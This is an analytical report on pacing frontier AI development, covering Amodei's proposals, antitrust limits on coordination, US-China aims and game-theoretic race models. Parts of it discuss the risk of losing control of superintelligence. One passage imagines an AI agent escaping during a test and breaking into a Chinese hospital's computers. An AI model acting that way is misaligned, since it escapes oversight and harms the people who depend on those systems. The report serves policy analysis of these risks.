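Cohere, Perplexity and the Institute of Foundation Models objected that a slowdown would freeze the leaders' advantage. Il Foglio describes how that could happen through a mechanism long known in economics as raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden it can easily bear and then asks the state to impose it on everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules.

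There is some evidence that the burden could be heavy. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. When Mistral launched its first reasoning models in 2025, it had signed sales contracts worth little more than half that annual amount. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but part of the cost doesn't shrink with the company. The arrangement also raises doubts about independence, because the company being evaluated pays the evaluator.

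Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of the objection. Slowing only the leaders would shrink their advantage. They would keep it only if the same limits applied to the followers, or if the cost of compliance kept new companies out. A company judging whether a pacing law would help or hurt it should therefore look first at which companies the law counts as frontier.

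That line is especially important for open developers, and Amodei's September essay offers them little guidance. The passages that set out his three steps don't mention open weights, and The American Conservative says he leaves out open-source models. He does propose a crackdown on distillation, which would make it harder for some open developers to catch up by learning from closed models.

Anthropic had already stated a position in July, when it didn't sign a letter from a group of companies and researchers in favour of open models. In a response quoted by Willison, it wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But a rule can heavily burden open models without banning them.

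Open developers object to rules that only closed models can meet, and the objection is stronger for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. A developer that plans to publish its weights can still assess the risks before training, admit evaluators and observe a waiting period. Meta, which publishes some of its models, accepted outside audits when it signed the accord. But a developer that has published its weights couldn't follow a rule to keep watching for misuse, because it can't see what people do with the model on their own machines. It also couldn't obey an order to withdraw the model from everyone who had downloaded it.

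Even rules that an open developer could meet might burden it more than they would a closed one, and Amodei's three steps don't include a side payment to compensate it.

Trump objected to slowing down at all. He called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay and said that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. Amodei replies that controls on chip exports can preserve the American lead while companies slow down. mtslive responds more directly in *America First*, claiming that no other country can produce a frontier model and asking whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Even if no other country can produce one now, a long enough slowdown would give China time to develop that ability.

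Others doubted that the companies would follow through. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Das that competition and business pressure would keep the models improving. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thought that people who believe they can control the speed of technology are "just deluding themselves". That seems a little too strong, since the pauses show that companies can stop a training run. But Diffie and Desai have reason to doubt that the companies can keep one another from resuming.

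### Why companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors even to try to agree on a slowdown. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain limits on output, as illegal without asking how much harm they did. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could view an agreement to pace development as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

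A good motive is not a reliable defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the court rejected the argument.

According to Holland & Knight, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial antitrust protection to companies that do research together. That protection would be hard to extend to an agreement to slow development, because promising not to train a model is nearly the opposite of joint research.

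*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described, before Amodei's essay, real concern inside frontier companies that working with competitors would attract antitrust regulators' attention.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the same difficulty in June, after Anthropic had floated a coordinated and verified pause.

The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. Two companies may also slow down at the same time if each decides for itself, so the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which needs no contract, might be lawful. But in a trust dilemma each company has to believe that the other will hold back, and the simplest way to create that belief is to talk about it. A plaintiff would use a record of that conversation to prove that the companies had an agreement.

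Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of this within hours. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and favours organising safety talks without an exemption. This suspicion is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could easily go on to discuss prices and release dates.

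The White House Accord doesn't seem to supply the waiver. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for safety, but a voluntary statement can't change a statute, even if a president signs it. Even if the government promised not to prosecute, customers or competitors could still sue. The companies can probably discuss how to test a model for dangerous skills without much legal risk, but a shared cap on training runs would be far riskier. Standards that slow everyone down as a side effect, such as requiring evaluators to approve the plans for a training run before it starts, fall between the two.

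A law that imposed the same limits on every frontier company would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. It would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing.

### What came of it by the end of November

| What the letter or the essay asked for | Position at the end of November 2026 |
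|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI development | Not in the accord |
| Evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company | Anthropic has begun, OpenAI has promised, and the accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Joint limits on the rate of progress | Not in the accord |
| An antitrust waiver | Not in the accord |
| Regulation of all frontier companies | Largely stalled in Congress |
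| Coordination with China | A hotline for reporting incidents |

Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both defended such releases by saying that they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic has since paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

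These releases are weaker evidence against a slowdown than they look, because companies start training a model months before releasing it. The autumn's models mostly reflect earlier decisions, and Anthropic's delay will affect what it can release in 2027.

By November Amodei had described the legislation he wanted in more detail. Besides evaluators and the waiting period, he wants companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and he wants the authorities to be able to block training or release if a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill on AI, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may not welcome it. Overriding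 a veto by Trump would require a two-thirds majority in each house.

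## Whether the United States and China want the same thing

President Trump and many American AI companies object to a slowdown on the grounds that China would win. This assumes that China is trying to win the same thing. If it isn't, the United States may be racing a country that has a different goal, and the terms of a deal between them would be very different.

### The case for different goals

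In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI that year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned yearly average, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

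Brookings argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. They have learned to get more out of each chip, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which halves the memory it needs. They publish most of their leading models, which wins them users abroad. They are also putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots.

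Government policy points the same way. China's AI Plus initiative supports the use of AI in manufacturing, scientific research, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) a target industry. Froman reports in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that official targets call for AI to reach 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. He credits these targets to the 14th Five-Year Plan, but that plan ended in 2025, and the figures appear to come from the AI Plus policy. He adds that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories.

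Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China, arguing that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI and that the race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the top leaders haven't made it a national priority. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They also find the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant around the world, so the American government may not share American companies' goal either.

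Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, made a related case in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the two powers aren't converging on the same technological or strategic path. They still compete, however. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. The two countries could want different things in one race and the same thing in another.

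It's also unclear how well China's policy is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a 2024 survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones used generative AI. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. These figures are weak evidence of what China wants, because a country can want to spread AI and still do it slowly.

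### The case that China wants AGI too

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but finds that the state hasn't reduced its support for AGI. It says China is pursuing AGI through the large models familiar in the West, such as DeepSeek's, while also pursuing it through AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect to a human brain, and embodied AI that learns continuously from the physical world.

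The robots that Brookings and Froman treat as a sign that China has a different goal from the United States might be a step towards the same one. CSET names several leading Chinese scientists who think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the world has limitless data to learn from.

Brookings names two Chinese executives as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a step on the way to superintelligence. These exceptions are important because DeepSeek and Alibaba make two of the best-known families of Chinese models.

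Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish China's companies from its government. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who said that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but that the idea doesn't drive Communist Party policy. One anonymous expert is thin evidence, and CSET would dispute the claim about Party policy. But if the expert is right, a treaty would be easier than the companies' ambitions suggest, because the state would be the signatory. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin) notes that the Chinese state can still direct private companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

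### A preference or a shortage of chips

Froman writes that China has taken its own path "by choice or by necessity". The difference matters because a developer that badly wanted AGI but had few chips would also work on efficiency, publish its models to attract outside help and look for ways to earn money from smaller systems. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to Foreign Affairs. Brookings accepts that necessity is part of the explanation, because American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on computing power. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips, never money.

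The best test is what happens when the chip shortage eases. The United States now lets Chinese companies buy the H200, a powerful but not leading Nvidia chip, under licence. Graylin reports that the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying any, and that none seemed to have been sold by the spring of 2026. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

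Beijing limited chip imports to protect its own chip industry. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have bought every chip it could get, so the limits are evidence against the view that China is rushing to reach AGI. They are not evidence against a longer race, because a government that expected to compete for AGI in the 2030s and feared that Washington would cut it off again might also limit imports to build up its own industry.

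Other evidence could separate the two explanations better:

- How Chinese developers divide the chips they have. A company that wants AGI would spend a large share of even a small supply on training its most ambitious models. A company that wants customers would spend most of it on running finished ones.
- What they do with chips they can rent abroad, beyond the reach of Beijing's import limits. Training frontier models there would suggest that only the shortage at home was holding them back.
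- Where the state pays for research that needs few chips. If it funds AGI there too, it probably wants AGI. CSET's finding about brain-inspired AI is evidence of this kind.
- What Chinese policy said before October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips. An emphasis on industry that is older than the restrictions can't be a response to them.

On present evidence, the big Chinese companies look constrained, and the government seems at least not to be in a hurry. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. A leadership that doubts AGI today could change its mind after seeing next year's test results.

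### What each answer means for a deal

A state that doesn't want AGI gives up little by agreeing not to build it. If China mainly wants better factories and cheap software, it would lose almost nothing under a cap on the size of the largest training runs, provided it could still train and run smaller models. But such a state may also see little danger in AGI. If its advisers think AGI is decades away, they will see little need for a treaty to prevent an AGI disaster.

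Even if China does not want to build AGI, it might still have a reason to sign an agreement, because its leaders could be alarmed by the thought of an American AGI. American restraint would then be valuable to them, and they would give up very little by offering their own in exchange.

Chips are an obvious thing to offer China in return for an agreement, but offering them could be a serious mistake if negotiators misjudge China's motives. If China prefers to spread AI through its economy, more American chips would mean more AI in its hospitals and factories. If China is holding back only because it lacks the means to race, the chips would restart the race. Negotiators who can't tell which is true should offer something less useful for training AI, such as tariff cuts.

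If China isn't racing, the United States may not need a treaty with it to slow down. A law that bound all American frontier companies would end most of the race, and Congress could pass it without China's agreement. But Congress couldn't ignore China completely when writing the law, because Chinese models are only months behind.

### Racing a rival who may not be racing

Suppose the United States has to choose between racing and holding back without knowing what China is doing. These invented payoffs are for the United States:

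| | China is racing | China isn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States races** | 3 | 8 |
| **United States holds back** | 0 | 10 |

If China isn't racing, an American race wastes money and takes needless risks, which costs 2. If China is racing, holding back costs 3, because the United States loses. Let q be the probability that China is racing. Racing is worth 3q + 8(1 − q), and holding back is worth 10(1 − q). Racing is the better choice if

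3q > 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 0.4.

With these payoffs, the United States should race only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that China is racing. For other payoffs, the threshold is the cost of a needless race divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of holding back against a racing rival. It moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the payoffs | Race if q is above |
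|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Losing to China is a disaster (−5 instead of 0) | 20% |
| Racing is more dangerous (worth 2 less in both cases) | 80% |
| The United States spots a Chinese race early and joins it (2 instead of 0) | 67% |
| China starts racing if the United States does (3 instead of 8) | 70% |

Two people who agree about China's intentions can therefore disagree about what to do. Someone who puts q at 30 per cent and dreads a Chinese victory should want to race, while someone who puts it at 60 per cent and mainly fears an accident should not. (A China that wants to race but lacks chips belongs somewhere between the columns, because it may be unable to win even if the United States slows down a little. Holding back is then less risky for as long as the shortage lasts.)

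The last row shows how American leaders could race by mistake. Suppose they put q at 50 per cent and assume that China won't react to what they do. They would then value racing at 5.5 and holding back at 5, so they would race. If China does react, racing is worth only 3, and they would have done much better to hold back. They may never discover the mistake, because they will see only that China is racing, as they had feared.

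### When both sides misjudge each other

The psychologist Scott Plous argued in the 1980s that the nuclear arms race was similar. He called it a perceptual dilemma, in which each side prefers joint disarmament to every other outcome but believes the other side would most like to be the only one armed.

Plous surveyed United States senators on how desirable it would be for their country if both superpowers disarmed, both armed, or only one disarmed, and on how they thought Soviet leaders would answer. The senators tended to rate joint disarmament best for the United States, but to think that Soviet leaders would prefer the United States to disarm alone.

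In terms of the games described at the start, both sides had the payoffs of a trust dilemma, but each thought the other had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore expected the other to race whatever happened, so it raced too. To stop racing, they had to find out what the other side wanted.

The senators' answers can't show that the Soviet Union preferred joint disarmament, which is half of Plous's claim. Politicians also have a reason to sound peaceful in a questionnaire. But their answers about the Soviet Union are good evidence of a belief that could keep an arms race going whether or not it was true.

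With AI, some people also profit from the belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements and white papers. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump at the start of his second term that "America Must Win the AI War". Graylin notes that the loudest supporters of this view are AI companies and investors who want lighter regulation and more government money. Their self-interest is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't make those claims false.

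Graylin thinks Washington is treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma when its commercial part is closer to a stag hunt. In his version, superintelligence is the stag, the United States is chasing it alone, and China is catching hares by putting AI to practical use. The analogy is somewhat strained, because catching a stag takes more than one hunter and an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. The trust dilemma is more useful when the reward for cooperating is restraint, as in Plous's case.

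### Why a promise of peace proves so little

On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Colby may well have meant what he said, but a Chinese official has little reason to give the statement much weight, because a government that did want to strangle China would have said the same.

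Suppose one government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is racing. Suppose also that a peaceful government would always declare peaceful aims, and a racing one would do so nine times out of ten. After hearing the declaration, the first government should lower its estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent.

Suppose the other government does something that a peaceful state would do 60 per cent of the time and a racing state 10 per cent of the time. The estimated probability that it is a racing state should then fall to 14 per cent. With the payoffs in the first table, that changes the best choice from racing to holding back.

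An act is convincing if a government that was lying about its aims would lose a lot by it, even if an honest one would lose little. A cap on the largest training runs, confirmed by inspectors, is a good example, because it would deny a racing state what it wanted but would hardly hinder a state that wanted robots. China could also close the AGI programmes that CSET describes, or require government approval for every frontier training run and publish the refusals. Acts that a government can quietly reverse the next month are much less convincing.

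Some sacrifices send a less clear signal. Turning down H200 chips is a sacrifice, but it also protects Chinese chip makers. Publishing a strong model gives rivals something valuable, but developers also have good business reasons to do it.

The United States has a particular difficulty because its chip controls are consistent with both a peaceful and a hostile aim. Amodei sees them as a way to buy time for a slowdown, but to Beijing they look the same as an attempt to win. A binding limit on American training runs would do more to distinguish the two aims than any statement about strangling China, and would be even more convincing if it came before China had offered anything.

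### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, China's foreign ministry called it an intergovernmental dialogue, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Keeping AI from criminals and terrorists is an easy place to start because neither government has to reveal whether it wants AGI.

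The two governments made their AI dialogue more concrete during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

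On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because test results would probably do more than a speech to change the mind of a government that doubts AGI is near or dangerous.

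The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules. By the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A country that is behind would gain from slowing the leader whatever its own aims were, so although China sounds like the side that wants restraint, Xi's words are no better evidence of aims than Colby's.

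The most specific result comes from the American side. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

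As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

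The incident channel doesn't limit what either country builds, so a country that is racing could join as readily as a peaceful one. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

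## A moratorium between two superpowers

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing leaves both governments free to build whatever they like. Under a moratorium on superintelligence, each would have to stop its own developers, possibly when they seemed closest to winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, Edward Roussel and colleagues use a small model to work out when a state would do that purely out of self-interest.

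### What each state weighs

Two states, a leader and a follower, each decide once whether to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no such risk, but it loses 0.15 in capability relative to a rival that races. The rest depends on four quantities:

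- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W rises with enmity and with the military value of coming first.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A catastrophe gives both states −C.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, so σ really measures luck. (It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.)

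If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, Δ shifts by 0.15 in its favour.

Take Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 3. Victory is then worth 1, total defeat 0 and a catastrophe −3. The leader wins 73 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice, 92 per cent if it races alone, and 38 per cent if only the follower races. A state that wins by racing gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 on average, and its rival gets 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 3 = −0.45. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader therefore expects 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × (−0.45) = 0.10. The same steps give the other payoffs, with the leader's first:

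| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| **Leader races** | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

This is a trust dilemma, though only just, because the follower's preference for a joint pause is very slight (0.27 against 0.25).

The top left cell also shows that under a joint pause in this model, one state still wins safely, and 73 per cent of the time it is the leader. Under a treaty that stopped both states for good, the leader would give up this advantage and the follower would no longer have to fear defeat. The model therefore probably makes a moratorium look too attractive to the leader and not attractive enough to the follower.

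### The four outcomes

Let q be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. In the example, q is 0.27 for the leader and 0.73 for the follower. By the formulas in the appendix to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

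In the example, the leader joins a pause once C reaches 0.39 and pauses alone once C reaches 4.3. The follower joins a pause only once C reaches 2.8 and pauses alone only once it reaches 13.4. The follower's thresholds are higher because it would probably lose a safe race, so it has more to gain from taking less care over safety.

Two of these thresholds decide what happens: the one at which the follower joins a pause and the one at which the leader pauses alone. Here are the resulting ranges of C for three different leads, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

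| Outcome | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise race ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

The leader pauses while the follower races only if the lead is more than about 0.13. Pausing sets the leader back 0.15 in capability, so a leader that far ahead can pause and still have a roughly even chance of winning, or better. The follower races because the pause improves its own chance of winning. An agreement would then have to give the follower something in return for pausing, since it would race even if it trusted the leader to pause.

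Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, but their thresholds are more mixed. Level states can keep racing up to a C of 8.9, much higher than when one is ahead. But a stable pause also becomes possible for them at a lower C, 1.6 compared with 2.8 when one state has a lead of 0.1.

This partly supports Goldstein and Salib's argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that rivals have the most reason to call off a race when it is close. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might want to run, but two runners at the starting line should both want to cancel. They make an exception for a state that already leads a race in which each step ahead is worth more than the last.

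Less ambition and a larger role for luck both favour a pause. If W falls to 0.7 with a lead of 0.1, the follower joins a pause once C reaches 1.7, and the leader pauses alone once it reaches 2.7. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, these thresholds fall to 1.2 and 1.4, because cutting corners no longer adds much to the chance of winning.

The 15 per cent risk is less certain than it looks. Roussel and colleagues infer it from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. But typical estimates for extinction are nearer 5 per cent. In the model, a 5 per cent risk would also mean that racing gains only 0.05 in capability. With a lead of 0.1, there would then be no range in which trust matters, and the leader would pause while the follower raced for any C between 2.3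 and 4.8.

### When only one state wants supremacy

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C, and leave differing beliefs to future work. The outcomes below are this report's own simple arithmetic, using separate values for each state in the same thresholds (Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, as before).

| | Leader | Follower | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seek supremacy and fear loss of control | W = 1, C = 3 | W = 1, C = 3 | Both pause if they trust each other |
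| Only the leader seeks supremacy | W = 1, C = 3 | W = 0.2, C = 3 | Both pause |
| Only the follower seeks supremacy | W = 0.2, C = 3 | W = 1, C = 3 | Both pause |
| Only the leader fears loss of control | W = 1, C = 3 | W = 1, C = 0 | Both race |
| Only the follower fears loss of control | W = 1, C = 0 | W = 1, C = 3 | Both race |
| The leader seeks supremacy without fear, and the follower fears without seeking it | W = 1, C = 0 | W = 0.2, C = 3 | Leader races, follower pauses |

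At these values, a pause needs both states to be afraid, but only one of them has to care little about supremacy. That state pauses whatever its rival does, so the rival no longer has to worry about being cheated. Fear on one side doesn't have the same effect, because the fearless state races anyway and the other then races too. (If the fearful state is the leader and its C is 5 instead of 3, it pauses alone and the follower races.)

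It also matters which state loses interest in supremacy. Starting from the first row, the leader's W has to fall only to 0.75 before the leader would pause whatever the follower did, while the follower's W would have to fall to 0.28. If the United States is ahead, a small change in what it wants could therefore have as much effect as a large change in what China wants. As the last row shows, China's lack of interest in AGI would not necessarily end the race by itself, since the leader may race alone.

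### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is self-defeating. As they reconstruct it, the case assumes that superintelligence would be a sudden leap that overcomes even nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

If both assumptions are true, a government that sees a rival's project nearing success has a reason to attack the rival's data centres, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then nobody would be racing against it. It might hide the project, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. A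 sudden leap would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and it would give the few people in charge of the winning system enough power to threaten American democracy.

Others have responded to the danger of war with different advice. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

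Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, and that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. How imperfect it could be depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it decides to build.

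On those assumptions, the United States holds back only if the chance of a Chinese project is smaller than the danger of its own. With that danger at 10 per cent, it must be more than 90 per cent confident that China will hold back. If the risks of war and domestic upheaval raised the danger to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, joint restraint is ten times as good as a joint race. Two entries in the table seem to have been transposed, and once they are corrected, each state would need only about 11 per cent confidence in the other's restraint.

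Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks no such restraint would last. He wrote in 2024 that "breakout" is too easy in a tight race, because whoever starts an intelligence explosion first might gain a decisive advantage within months. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as using it, so a state that had held back couldn't retaliate. He thinks deterrence therefore fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

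A philosophy teacher who quotes both men in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates when they would be right. Let winning safely be worth G, let a catastrophe cost H, and let a joint pause be worth 0. If d is the probability of catastrophe, building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − d)G − dH. A state prefers to pause alongside its rival if

d > G/(G + H)

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is correct if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

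This condition doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It only raises the confidence each state needs in its rival, as it did in the trust dilemma at the start.

Aschenbrenner's objection therefore survives in a weaker form. A government may sincerely prefer a joint pause and still race because it can't be confident enough of its rival, especially if a breach would succeed before anyone could respond. (How long inspectors could maintain that confidence is a separate question.)

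### Returns before AGI, and how soon it might come

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between the United States and China in which the game they are playing depends on what both countries believe. RAND, an American research organisation, published the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Each country chooses baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country at baseline beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half, and if either country accelerates, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

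(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, this gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. When c is above 2.4, joint restraint also becomes an equilibrium.

In RAND's model, joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the cost c is, because a country bears the full cost once its rival accelerates, so its own caution protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe. Enough fear therefore ends the race by itself in their model but not in RAND's. Neither model establishes which assumption is closer to the truth, which negotiators would want to know.

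Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that in each round without AGI, each country earns 0.5 if both stay at baseline and 0.4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 0.6. If either country ever accelerates, both accelerate in every later round.

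In this invented example, if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, a country expects a payoff of 10.5 from keeping to the baseline and about 9.0 from breaking away. At 50 per cent, it expects 6.5 and 6.7 respectively. Cooperation fails once the chance rises a little above 40 per cent. The longer the countries expect to wait for AGI, the more they stand to lose from a permanent race.

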